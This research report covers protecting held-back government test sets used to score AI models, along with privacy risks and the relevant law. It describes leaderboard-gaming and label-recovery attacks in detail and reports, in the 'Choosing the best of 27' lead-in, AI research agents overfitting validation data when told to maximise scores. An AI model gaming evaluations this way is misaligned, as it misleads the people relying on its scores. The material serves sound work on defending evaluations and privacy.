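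The constants left out of "of the order of" matter here. With 10,000 records and 1,000 submissions, their theorem limits the error to about 16 points at best, which is more than the simple attack causes. At this size, the case for the Ladder rests more on experiments. Blum and Hardt simulated a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden answers and attacked it. Scores reported in Kaggle's usual way became badly inflated, while those from a version of the Ladder that sets its own step stayed within the range expected from chance.

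A tester can get a stronger guarantee by revealing even less. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tell the developer only whether each model beat the previous best. For 5,000 records, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, they can guarantee that the first improved model's score is within 2.4 points of its true value and the seventh's within 4.7. By the same formula, the seventh's score would be within 4.5 points for 10,000 records and 1,000 submissions. In their experiments, AI research agents built models for eight tasks and did at least as well with yes-or-no feedback as with full scores.

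Blum and Hardt show that no method of scoring k models on n records can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k ÷ n), even if developers finished every model before seeing any scores. Earlier work that they cite also suggests that, under a standard assumption about hard computing problems, no practical algorithm can accurately score many more than n² adaptively chosen models. The Ladder avoids this second limit by tracking only the best model's score.

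Hardt later narrowed the gap with the "Shaky Ladder", which adds random noise to both the comparison and the published score. Its error shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.4), where n is the number of records, compared with n^(−1/3) for the original. Halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many records with the Shaky Ladder, compared with eight times as many with the original and four times as many for models finished in advance.

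Hardt also proved that this improvement requires noise, because no method that publishes nearly exact scores can do better than the original Ladder. In one attack that shows why, a developer who knows the answers to some easy records gets them wrong on purpose at first, then corrects a few with each submission. Each submission beats the last, so the Ladder keeps publishing scores. In Hardt's simulations of a simpler attack, noise about three times as large as the chance variation in a random guess's score removed most of the harm. On 10,000 records, that would be about 1.5 percentage points.

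The original Ladder can fail badly on small datasets. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, attacked it using simulated data on 120 people, with the public scores calculated from a third of them. They added one variable at a time to a model, always choosing one that had made the Ladder publish a better score. After ten rounds and nearly 10,000 submissions, the model's published error was 0.4, but its true error was about 1, no better than guessing the average. They propose scoring each model on many random resamples of the data and publishing the average, which makes the small differences that the attack relies on harder to detect. They point out that this matters most for clinical data, which organisers can't easily replace.

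### The reusable holdout

Another algorithm, Thresholdout, uses two sets of records. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, let developers use a training set freely and protect a second set, the holdout. The algorithm starts with a budget and scores each model on both sets:

1. If the two scores are close, for example within four points, report the training score.
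2. If they are further apart, report the holdout score with some random noise, and take one unit from the budget.
3. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

The threshold also varies randomly, so developers can't work out its exact value. A developer whose training scores hold up learns nothing beyond that fact. The proof uses differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a result can depend on any one record. It shows that developers can ask an enormous number of questions, provided they rarely overfit the training set.

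In one experiment, Dwork and colleagues gave a simulated analyst 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases. Each case had 10,000 random variables and a random label, so no model could be expected to do better than 50% on new cases. The analyst picked 500 variables that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined them into a model, which scored over 63% on both sets. With Thresholdout in place, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true 50%.

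As with the Ladder, the formal guarantee requires far more data than the experiment used. To keep the answers to 1,000 questions within 10 points of the truth, the theorem requires about 1.7 million records for each unit of budget. A tax authority has that many returns, but far fewer random audits. Dwork and colleagues say these settings are not meant for direct use.

A health service could not hand out patient records as a training set, but it could keep a practice set and a holdout set inside its trusted research environment. It could then report scores from the practice set and use the holdout only to check them. The proof still holds because it requires only an initial estimate, which can come from any source.

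### What happens in real competitions

In practice, people overfit test sets much less than the theory allows. Kaggle competitions are a good place to check this, because Kaggle scores entries on one part of the test data during a competition and uses another part to decide the winner. If entrants were overfitting to the first part, their scores would drop on the second.

Blum and Hardt studied a competition to predict the quality of photographs, in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions. The leading entries did slightly worse on the 3,600 cases used for the public scores than on the 8,400 that decided the winner. This is the opposite of what overfitting would cause, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

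*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) extended this to 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Even among the best entries, any overfitting typically added less than one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had very small test sets or had not divided their data at random. In a competition on brain recordings, for example, the two parts of the data came from different people. Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting reuse makes scores more reliable at all.

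In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, after years of heavy use. They collected new images by following the original procedures, then tested old and new models on them. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower than on the original images for CIFAR-10, and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

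Recht and colleagues think scores fell because the new images were a little harder. Overfitting should have lowered the newer models' scores the most, because those models had the most opportunity to adapt to the old images. But the ranking hardly changed, and each point gained on the old images corresponded to a gain of 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images.

The results may be mild partly because competing models are alike. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues that if models mostly fail on the same images, testing another one reveals little new. Successful methods may also be too simple to contain much information about a particular test set. Bertran and colleagues had an agent develop a small language model, then summarised its method in 16 tokens. Other agents given only this summary and the training data built models that were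 just as good.

These findings are reassuring for an agency with thousands of records, but its developers would have different incentives from Kaggle entrants, who win nothing by inflating their public scores because Kaggle awards prizes based on other data. A company whose published score could win it a health service contract would have much more to gain. Bertran and colleagues found that their agents did overfit when they could access the validation data and were told to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the result on those data was more than 10% better than on fresh data.

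### Choosing the best of 27

Developers can also inflate a score by testing many versions and publishing only the best result, even if they learn nothing from earlier scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site let some companies test models privately and choose which scores to make public. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

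To see how much luck was involved, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The paper also simulates the effect of testing more versions, but its figures are inconsistent. It gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. Several members of the team work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, but the experiment with identical copies is convincing regardless.

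The same selection would inflate scores on government records. Suppose a developer has 27 equally good models that are each right 80% of the time but make unrelated errors. On average, the highest score would be about 0.8 points too high with 10,000 records and nearly 5 points too high with 277 patients. Versions of one model tend to make similar errors, so the real effect would usually be smaller.

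Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. Publication would let readers see that the best score was the best of 27, but it would not make that score more accurate.

Testers can also inflate a score by reusing records. A language model's score depends partly on the wording of its instructions, so staff may try several wordings on the same records and report the highest score. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls the resulting overestimate a "winner's curse". Staff can avoid it by choosing the wording on one group of records and reporting the score on another.

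### Overlapping samples and the load factor

A tester with a large reserve doesn't have to use all of it every time. MIDRC, the American medical imaging repository, can draw a separate sample from its reserved scans for each test. These samples will overlap, however, and MIDRC measures the overlap with the load factor, which is the average number of test samples that each image has been in.

Suppose an agency draws 2,000 of its 10,000 records at random for each of ten tests. Each record is then used twice on average, so the load factor is 2. Any two samples share about 400 records, and about a tenth of the records are never used.

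When MIDRC's researchers tried this with a model that predicts the severity of Covid-19 from chest X-rays, scores varied less from sample to sample as the load factor rose, and they remained steady at load factors well above 1. But steady scores can still be inflated, and the load factor is the same whether ten developers take one test each or one developer takes all ten, so an agency should also count how often each developer has submitted a model.

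Fresh samples weaken the boosting attack because each score depends on a different fifth of the records. In the example with 1,000 sets of coin tosses, the attacker's gain would fall from about 7 points to about 3. But everyone's scores also become less precise, with the margin of error for a single test rising from 1.4 points to 3.0 when it uses only 2,000 records.

### Rules an agency could adopt

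Submission limits do the most to prevent deliberate attacks, and they are easy to explain. The limit should apply to a company and all its subsidiaries together, because a developer could otherwise get around it by submitting under several names. An agency could allow three submissions a year on a set of thousands of records, but perhaps only one on a set of a few hundred. The agency should publish the score of every model it tests.

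Rounding scores gives only limited protection. If the agency rounded to whole percentages, about 160 of the 1,000 coin-toss sets would still show 51% or more, and a vote among those would reach nearly 58%. Rounding to the nearest five points would stop this version of the attack, but it would also hide differences that matter to a buyer. The Ladder is a better way to withhold information while developers are still improving a model. Once the model is on sale, though, a health service needs to know how often it is wrong, even if it hasn't beaten the best score so far.

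The agency could meet both needs by splitting its reserve, as Kaggle does. Developers would get limited feedback from one part, and the agency would use the other only to score the version they intend to sell.

Reporting separate scores for groups of patients or kinds of error requires particular care. The Ladder reveals little because few models beat the previous best, but with separate scores, many more models can be the best at something. Allouah and Duchi prove that this protection weakens rapidly as the number of separate scores grows. They tested it by letting their attacker see a submission's score on each task whenever no earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task. The false-winner rate rose from about half of the trials to 95%.

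A health service still needs to know whether a model fails older patients more often. It could publish those results once, for the finished model, and leave them out of the feedback during development.

### What yearly renewal costs

The surest remedy is to use a new set of records each year, because scores on the old set reveal only general information about the new one. The new records also include events from after the latest models' training cutoffs. MIDRC already adds some scans from each new batch to its reserve, according to *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC*. An agency that wanted a completely new set would need different patients, because a patient's GP record this year contains most of last year's.

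New answers can take a lot of work to produce. If a pharmacist took ten minutes to review each file, 10,000 files would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. Other answers can't be known until later. A test set based on reoffending within two years must use decisions that are at least two years old, and a tax audit may take even longer.

Renewing the records also makes it harder to compare models from different years. Suppose model A scored 80% on the 2026 records and model B scored 83% on the 2027 records. B may be better, or the 2027 records may be easier. Even if the two sets are equally difficult, the margin of error on the 3-point difference is about 1.1 points with 10,000 records in each. If both models had been tested on the same 10,000 records and disagreed on 6% of the answers, the margin would have been about 0.5 points, because most of the luck in which records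 were chosen would have affected both scores equally.

The agency can reduce this problem by also running model A on the 2027 records. If A now scores 76%, the new set is harder and B's real lead is about 7 points. To make sure old models remain available for this, the agency should choose open-weight models and keep copies. It will also need several models of different abilities. On the new CIFAR-10 images, a model that had scored 98.4% lost 2.9 points, while one that had scored 93.0% lost 8.1, so a correction based on a single old model would have been wrong for most of the others.

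A change in coding can lower scores even if patients and doctors behave as before. In October 2015, American hospitals switched to ICD-10, a much more detailed set of diagnosis codes. A model trained on the old codes might have scored lower on the next year's records simply because the codes had changed. An agency could convert both years to the same codes, but an old code is often too general to show which new code applies.

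Changes in policy are harder to correct for, because they change the right answers. If a new law abolishes a tax deduction, a return claiming it would have been correct last year but is wrong this year, and a model trained before the change may miss the error. The old models that the agency uses for comparison will miss it too, so their scores will fall, and the agency could conclude that the new records are harder when in fact the models are out of date. The agency should therefore compare years using only cases that the new law doesn't affect. It should report the affected cases separately, because they would matter most to a tax authority choosing a model for this year's returns.

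## Can test scores reveal the people in the records?

Two exact scores can be enough to reveal a fact about one person, and thousands can reveal the outcomes of nearly everyone in a test set, though an attacker usually has to know a lot about those people already. Adding random noise to the scores limits the risk. The scores stay nearly as accurate when a public body publishes a few of them on thousands of records, but scores for small groups can become useless.

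### Subtracting one score from another

Suppose a court service tests a model on 1,000 defendants and reports that it correctly forecast whether 851 of them would reoffend. One defendant then has their file removed, and the model is right about 850 of the remaining 999, so it must have been right about the missing defendant. An employer who knows that person's history could enter it into the same model, see the forecast and learn whether the person was convicted again.

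Statisticians call this differencing. Guidance from the UK's Government Analysis Function warns that it can happen whenever two tables differ only slightly, such as one for children aged 0 to 4 and one for children aged 0 to 5. The guidance adds that administrative data usually include most of the eligible population, so an outsider can assume that a particular person is in them. A small sample from millions of records is safer, as long as nobody reveals who is in it.

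A developer can get the same result by submitting a model twice, the second time with its yes-or-no answer reversed only for a dentist born in Leeds on a certain day. The change in the number of correct answers shows which answer was right. If the number stays the same, nobody in the test set fits the description, which may also be useful to know.

Less precise scores reveal less. In the court example, the score is 85.1% both before and after the removal. If the model had been wrong about the missing defendant, the score would have risen to 85.2%, so one decimal place is enough to reveal the answer. In whole percentages, the score would be 85% in every case. But rounding can fail to hide the change when the score is near a rounding boundary. If a model is right about 855 of the 1,000 defendants, its score is 85.5%, which rounds to 86%. Removing a defendant it was right about lowers the score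 to 85.49%, which rounds to 85%. A determined developer could adjust a model until its score was next to such a boundary.

If a model gets a perfect score on a group, anyone who knows that score and the model's forecasts for those people also knows their outcomes, without having to subtract one score from another.

### Recovering the answer key

An accuracy score on 1,000 records has only 1,001 possible values, so it can reveal at most about ten yes-or-no facts. Log-loss, a common score for forecasts given as probabilities, can reveal far more. It is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct answers. If the probabilities differ from record to record, almost every possible answer key produces a different score.

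Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, used reported scores to cheat in a competition on cervical cancer screening. Whitehill mostly submitted carefully chosen guesses for four or six images at a time, with uninformative guesses for the rest, and then searched for the labels that would produce the reported score. Fewer than 100 submissions were enough to recover all 512 labels. Whitehill reached fourth place out of 848 without training a model on any images, then fell to 225th when the final ranking included images that the earlier scores had not covered.

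Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores*, found a neater method based on prime numbers. The attacker gives each record its own prime, p, and submits p ÷ (p + 1) as the probability of "yes". Their example has five records:

| Record | Prime | Submitted probability of "yes" | True answer | Probability given to the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
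| 1 | 2 | 2/3 | No | 1/3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3/4 | Yes | 3/4 |
| 3 | 5 | 5/6 | Yes | 5/6 |
| 4 | 7 | 7/8 | No | 1/8 |
| 5 | 11 | 11/12 | Yes | 11/12 |

The numbers in the last column multiply to 165 ÷ 6,912, which gives a log-loss of 0.747. The attacker knows that the denominator is 6,912 whatever the answers are, so they can work backwards:

6,912 × e^(−5 × 0.747) ≈ 165 = 3 × 5 × 11

Only one set of primes multiplies to 165, so the second, third and fifth answers must be "yes".

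One score could in theory reveal any number of answers this way, but computers store numbers with limited precision, and a single score reliably revealed only about ten. Aggarwal and colleagues recovered every label in a set of 569 tumour records and in another of 25,000 film reviews, using one submission for every five records. They assume the attacker knows the number of records, can choose a probability for each and receives a score that covers them all.

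A second paper by the same team, *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (2021), extends the attack to other scores, including squared error, another common way to score probabilities. It also shows that modest noise is not a safe defence if the attacker knows how large the noise can be, and that a developer could hide the attack inside an ordinary-looking neural network.

The AUC, which measures how well a model ranks records, is harder to exploit. *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (Whitehill, 2015) gives an example with four records and forecasts of 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4. If the AUC is 0.75, the answers can only be yes, no, yes and no. On 100 records, an AUC of 0.985 would reveal 24 answers, but only to someone who knew that exactly 55 of the 100 were "yes". Working out every answer soon becomes impractical, because the number of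 possible sets of answers that fit a given AUC grows exponentially with the number of records.

A full ROC curve, which shows the rates of correct detections and false alarms at every threshold, can reveal more than the AUC. Whitehill cites a simulation in which an attacker who already knew 90 of 100 labels used the curve to recover the other 10 with high accuracy.

A developer who recovers an answer key may still not know whom each answer describes. Kaggle's entrants could match each label to an image because they had the images. A developer who never sees a court service's files would learn only that the answer was "yes" for some record to which the model gave a probability of 5/6. That could help the developer inflate a score, but it would reveal something about a particular defendant only if the developer knew enough of that person's file to work out which probability the model gave it.

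### How many scores would expose everyone?

In 2003 Dinur and Nissim proved that approximate statistics can also reveal individual secrets. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains their two theorems. The attacker knows everything about n people except whether each person has a secret trait, and asks how many people in various groups have it. The questions define these groups by people's characteristics, never by name.

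In the first theorem, the attacker asks about every possible group of the n people in the records, which takes 2ⁿ questions. If every answer is off by at most 5% of n, the attacker can work out the secrets of at least 80% of the people. Asking that many questions is impossible in practice for more than a few dozen people.

The second theorem needs only a number of random questions proportional to n, and an ordinary computer can do the calculation, but the errors must be well below √n. For 10,000 people, √n is 100 people, or one percentage point.

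Accuracy scores can reveal which defendants reoffended. If a model predicts reoffending for an arbitrary half of the defendants and not for the rest, the number it gets right depends on how many in each half reoffended. An attacker would need roughly 10,000 such scores to expose 10,000 defendants, so a limit of three submissions a year would easily prevent this. But if the court service also published exact scores for 50 separate groups of 200, a few hundred submissions could expose all 50 groups at once.

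Cohen and colleagues warn that preventing reconstruction does not guarantee privacy. A tester could calculate every score from a random half of the records. This would make it impossible to reconstruct the other half, but the people in the half used would still have no protection.

### Differential privacy and its budget

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn from one person's record, whatever else they know. Let D and D′ be two sets of records that differ in one person's record, and let A be a procedure that publishes scores with some randomness. A is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

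Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives more protection. With ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with one version of a person's record as with another. Someone who thought a defendant was as likely to have reoffended as not could become at most 73% sure from the effect of that defendant's record on the result.

The definition still allows general conclusions. If a model's forecasts are correct for 95% of defendants, an employer can put a lot of trust in its forecast for any one of them, even someone who was not in the test set.

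The usual way to meet the definition is to add random noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. Lecture notes from the University of Washington prove that the scale of the noise must equal the largest change one person can make to the result, divided by ε. One person can change an accuracy score on 10,000 records by at most 1/10,000, or 0.01 percentage points.

Budgets add up. If an agency has a total budget of 1 and divides it equally among 100 scores, each score gets 0.01. The scale of the noise is then (1 ÷ 10,000) ÷ 0.01 = 0.01, or one percentage point. For a group of 200, one person can change the score by half a point, so the noise is 50 times as large:

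| Scores published | Budget for each | Noise scale, 10,000 records | Noise scale, 200 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 points | 0.5 points |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 points | 5 points |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 point | 50 points |

The noise stays within three times its scale about 95% of the time. Ten scores on 10,000 records would be almost as useful as exact ones. With 100 scores, the noise could move each one by up to 3 points, about four times the sampling error of roughly 0.7 points for a model that is right 85% of the time. If the model's true score on a group of 200 were 85%, the published score could easily be 40% or 130%.

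A looser version of the definition allows a small probability, δ, that the limit fails. If δ is one in a million, the agency can use a different kind of noise, with a standard deviation over 100 scores of about 0.5 points instead of 1.4.

A single privacy budget has to cover all developers, because they can share their scores or read them on a public leaderboard. The agency should also store each noisy score and return the same one if the same model is submitted again. Otherwise, the agency would have to count each repeat against the budget, or a developer could average away the noise by submitting the same model many times.

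Governments already add noise to some published figures. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions adds random error to its online tables, according to its *Data Confidentiality* document. The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census after demonstrating a reconstruction attack in 2018.

### Can one budget also prevent overfitting?

The noise that hides a person's outcome also makes it harder to fit a model to the test set. In the coin-toss attack on 10,000 records, an attacker who reversed the low-scoring sets would raise the apparent accuracy by about 3 points with 100 submissions if the scores were exact. One point of Laplace noise would reduce that gain to about 1.4 points.

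Dwork and colleagues, whose Thresholdout algorithm relies on this connection, show that the protection holds even when developers use each score to decide what to test next. An agency could therefore set one budget for each test set, deduct from it for every score and retire the set when the budget ran out.

However, a budget that is reasonable for privacy may give a weak guarantee against overfitting. The simplest theorem limits average overfitting to e^ε − 1. With ε = 1, that limit is over 170 percentage points, which is useless because scores can't differ by more than 100. Limiting average overfitting to about 2 points this way would require a total budget of 0.02. Splitting that budget across 100 scores on 10,000 records would add noise with a scale of 50 points to each score. Submission limits and the Ladder are more practical ways to control overfitting.

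The two aims also differ because privacy protects each person in the test set, while a valid score has to describe the whole population. A developer who is told only whether a model beat the previous best learns too little to overfit much. But if the two models' predictions differ for just one defendant, that yes-or-no answer could reveal the defendant's outcome. Dwork and colleagues make the general point that short answers can keep scores valid without being differentially private.

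Replacing the records makes scores reliable again, but it can't restore the privacy that people in the old test set have lost, because the old scores remain public. If the agency picks the same patient again next year, it should add together both years' privacy budgets for that patient.

### Fairness tests need the riskiest scores

*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) notes that averages can hide large differences between protected groups, such as ethnic groups. A health service therefore needs a separate score for each group to detect poor results for a minority. But each person has more effect on the score of a smaller group, so the service must add more noise to that score to protect their privacy.

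*From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) gives the example of groups of 10,000 and 100 people, and says the smaller group's results would have ten times as much noise. Laplace noise added to an accuracy score would actually be a hundred times as large for the smaller group. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* lists this effect as a hazard, because noise that falls mostly on small groups can create or amplify systemic bias. A model could perform poorly for a minority group without anyone being able to tell from the published scores.

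Fairness scores can also reveal who belongs to which group. Hamman, Chen and Dutta (2022), in *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?*, describe a company whose developers may not see customers' race or sex, but can ask a compliance team how much a model's approval rate differs between two groups. If the developers change the decision for one customer, the way the difference changes reveals that customer's group. With enough questions, they can identify the group of everyone in the test data, and they need fewer questions when one group is very small. Hamman and colleagues propose adding noise to the team's answers and tailoring it to the dataset, which in their tests gave more accurate answers than ordinary Laplace noise.

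If a health service published group scores only for the finished model, to limit overfitting, it would also have more of its privacy budget left for them. Each patient belongs to only one age group, so scores for every age group use no more of the budget than a score for one, provided that patients' ages need no protection. Suppose the service uses a budget of 0.25 for the age scores and 0.25 for the ethnicity scores. For a group of 200, the noise would have a scale of 2 points and would usually change a score by no more than 6. The ordinary sampling error is similar, at about 5 points for a model that is right 85% of the time, so the scores could reveal a large failure but not a small one.

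Larger groups would help with both kinds of error. The health service has plenty of older patients, but a pharmacist would have to review every extra file. For a very small ethnic group, there may not be enough patients in the whole country. In that case, the service could let an independent examiner see the exact scores inside the trusted research environment and publish only a general conclusion. Even that conclusion could reveal something about a patient if it depended on that one person, so the examiner should not repeat the exercise after each small change to the model.

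### Written answers and examples of mistakes

A privacy budget for scores does not cover a model's written answers. A model that checks prescriptions will often repeat parts of the patient's file in its explanation. A malicious developer could also build a model that hides other details from the file in its choice of words, so removing names from the answers would not make them safe to send back to the developer.

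Published examples of mistakes carry a particular risk because they include the right answer. A report that a model wrongly predicted that a defendant would reoffend also reveals that the court found no new offence. A relative might recognise the case even if the report didn't name the defendant.

Researchers have tried rewriting texts with differential privacy, but the guarantees are much weaker than those for scores. *Aligning Language Models for Differentially Private Text Generation* (2026) tested its method on mental health posts and customer reviews with privacy budgets of 250, 750 and 1,500. Even a budget of 250 allows the same result to be about 10¹⁰⁸ times as likely with one original text as with another, so any real protection has to be demonstrated with simulated attacks. These budgets aren't directly comparable with a budget of 1 for scores, because hiding a whole text is harder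 than hiding one person's effect on an average.

Rewriting can also spoil the example. If it changed either dose in the NHS medication study's ramipril case, readers might no longer see why the model was wrong. Fictional cases written by a pharmacist would avoid both problems.

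## Is it lawful, and should records be kept for testing rather than training?

A public body can usually test a company's model on its own records when it is deciding whether to use that model. The law is less clear when the main purpose is to give the developer a score. Reserving a small set of records for testing would take very little away from training, except where reliable answers are scarce.

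| Record | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP record | Quality checks, or research with safeguards, under HIPAA | Effective anonymisation, consent or special approval | A permit under the European Health Data Space, from March 2029 |
| Tax return | Tax administration, under section 6103 | The tax authority's own work, or accredited research | Mostly national law |
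| Court file | Each court's rules | The court's permission, or accredited research on justice data | Mostly national law |

### The United States

The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) covers information that a federal agency collected under a promise to use it only for statistics. The act defines a statistical purpose as describing, estimating or analysing the characteristics of groups without identifying their members. Developing methods for that work also counts, so a statistical agency could test a model that sorts survey answers into job categories.

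Ranking commercial chatbots for other departments is harder to justify. The result would be an average that describes the chatbots rather than a group of people. Staff who wilfully disclose protected information face up to five years in prison, so an agency is unlikely to rely on a doubtful reading of the law. CIPSEA does not cover the records a tax office or hospital uses in its daily work, unless a statistical agency has obtained a copy under the same promise.

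Section 6103 of the tax code makes returns confidential unless an exception applies. IRS staff may use them for tax administration, and contractors may receive them for services that support it, including equipment testing. Testing a model that the IRS might use to choose audits fits these exceptions, but a public ranking of models that companies want to sell to accountants does not obviously fit.

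HIPAA, the health privacy law, makes a similar distinction. A hospital may use patients' records without their permission to assess the quality of its own care, as long as producing general knowledge is not the main aim. If that is the main aim, the work counts as research, which HIPAA's rules define to include testing and evaluation. The hospital then needs patients' permission or a waiver from a review board, unless it removes identifying details to the rules' standard. A hospital checking a model for its own wards can therefore use records more easily than an agency building a national leaderboard.

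None of these laws governs court files. Federal and state courts set their own rules, so a national test would need agreements with many courts.

### The United Kingdom

The Digital Economy Act 2017 lets public authorities share information for research once they have removed identifying details. The UK Statistics Authority must accredit the researchers, the project and the system that holds the data, and the research must be in the public interest. The power can cover tax and justice data but excludes information held for health services or adult social care. It suits coded tables better than whole court files, because it is hard to remove identifying details from documents such as probation reports.

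The tax authority, HMRC, may use information it collected for one of its functions to carry out another. It could therefore test a model for its own compliance work more simply, without using the research power.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it easier to describe a model test as research. Under the Act, scientific research can be commercial and privately funded, and can include technological development. The Act's definition of statistical purposes also covers work that produces aggregate results, provided nobody uses them to make decisions about a particular person in the data. An accuracy score fits that description well. But these definitions apply only to data protection law. They don't give developers a right to the records, and they leave doctors' duty of confidence in place.

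That duty comes from court decisions rather than an act of Parliament. Doctors may share a patient's information for the patient's own care because they can assume consent. For other purposes they generally need explicit consent, a legal requirement, an overriding public interest or special approval under health service law. The duty does not prevent the use of records that no longer identify anyone.

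A dispute in London showed that testing an app on patients' records does not count as caring for those patients. The Royal Free hospital trust gave DeepMind, Google's AI company, identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to test the safety of an app that warned staff about kidney injury. The National Data Guardian, who advises on patient confidentiality, concluded that the trust could not rely on assumed consent because it had not transferred the records for the patients' care. In 2017 the data protection regulator found that the trust had broken the law. A test on coded records in a trusted research environment (TRE) would be much easier to defend, but a health service could not justify it just by saying that the model might one day help patients.

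### The European Union

Of these laws, only the European Health Data Space Regulation lists the testing of AI systems as a reason for access to health records. Article 53(1)(e)(ii) (EUR-Lex, the EU's legal website) permits the "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms", including AI systems, as part of scientific research that benefits patients, health professionals or health administrators. The rules on research access to most health records take effect on 26 March 2029, one of the application dates listed in EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327* (2025).

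Each country will have a health data access body, which issues permits and provides the records in a secure system. Companies can apply for research permits. According to KEI (2026), a briefing from the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International, applicants must be based in the European Economic Area, or in a country that offers Europeans similar access or has joined the EU's network. An American developer would not have to apply if a European health service held the permit and ran the test.

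Getting access to the records could take up to eight months under the rules in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), or 14 if the access body uses both of the main extensions. The access body has three months to decide on a permit, the organisation holding the records then has three months to supply them, and the access body has two more to make them available. Public bodies can apply for repeated access to updated data, which would suit a permanent testing service better than a new permit for every model.

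Several of the regulation's rules would help such a service. Users must publish their results within 18 months, in anonymous form. Anyone who tries to identify a patient or takes personal records out of the secure system risks a fine of up to €20 million, or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover if that is higher. The regulation also bans the use of records for advertising or marketing. A developer could probably mention an official score in a brochure, but running a test only to get a score for marketing might break the rule.

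The regulation also creates a problem for a held-back test set, because the same clause permits both training and testing. A hospital must supply records for any approved permit, and the access body can fine it for each day it withholds them to obstruct their use. A hospital that kept a reserve of records out of every training project could therefore break the law.

The access body would be in a stronger position, since it must limit each permit to the data the applicant needs. A developer asking for two million patients' records would rarely need the 10,000 that the body had set aside. This reading seems reasonable, but nobody can be sure until the rules apply. Very small businesses are exempt from supplying records unless national law requires it, so a test set could miss the patients of many small GP practices.

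Tax and court records fall outside the health regulation, but Article 59 of the EU's AI Act offers one possible route. It lets organisations reuse personal data to develop, train and test certain public-interest AI systems in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial scheme. The permitted areas include the quality of public services. Its strict conditions include deleting the data afterwards, so it suits a single trial better than a permanent reserve of test records.

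### What is Britain's National Data Library opening?

Much government policy aims to give AI developers more public data, which could leave less material for future tests. Britain's National Data Library has so far opened almost nothing that a tester would want to reserve, although it sounds like an example of such a policy.

In January 2026 the government described the plan in a progress update, *National Data Library* (2026). The plan had more than £100 million in funding and five early projects, one of which would explore making legal data from the National Archives ready for AI. The library launched in June (Wray, *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project*). According to a government press release from that month, *Faster support for children to get school ready*, the library offered only non-personal, aggregated data, such as traffic levels.

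In practice the library is a rebuilt version of data.gov.uk, the open data portal. It lists over 46,000 datasets and more than 80 new collection pages, according to a minister's written answer from October (UK Parliament, *Research*, 2026). Commercial developers can use it, and most datasets need no approval. According to Lanman and Panayotova's *The National Data Library* (2026), the library links to data that other organisations publish and does not hold the data centrally.

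In its roadmap from October, the National Data Library (2026) describes helping users find data "beyond open data" as a long-term aim, not a commitment. Hosting data and providing tools to exchange them are outside its current scope. The library could therefore list a government test set but not run the tests.

The Health Data Research Service is more likely to host one. According to the January update, it has up to £600 million from the government and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, and should become a single access point for national and regional health datasets by December 2030. In December 2026 the service announced £7.2 million for eleven research projects, according to its *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments* (2026). If all requests to train models on these datasets went through one organisation, it could leave the same reserved patients out of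 every project. Adding that rule later would be harder, because researchers would already have trained models on some of those patients' records.

Responsibility for such a decision is now divided. The library belongs to the culture department, according to the web page *National Data Library Expert Advisory Group* (2026). Civil Service World's *AI strategy is only as strong as its digital and data foundations* (2026) warns that separating AI policy from data policy could make decisions harder. A test set would need both the AI policy team, to deal with developers, and the data policy team, to deal with the organisations that hold the records.

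### What would training lose?

Johnson and Refsum, writing for the Tony Blair Institute, argue for wide use of public data because AI is only as powerful as the data it learns from. They say much of Britain's best public data is split between departments, hard to access and badly organised for training. They want the National Data Library to link these data securely and the law to allow more responsible commercial use. They estimate that spending £200 million on linking data could bring £1 billion in benefits at first, and that a mature system could bring up to £13 billion a year.

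Those figures cover research and public services in general, so they do not show what a country would lose by reserving a small part of its records. But the objection is still a good one, because testing can reveal a model's failures but can't fix them. A model that has learned little about British patients may miss illnesses that are more common among them, or recommend a service that their area does not offer.

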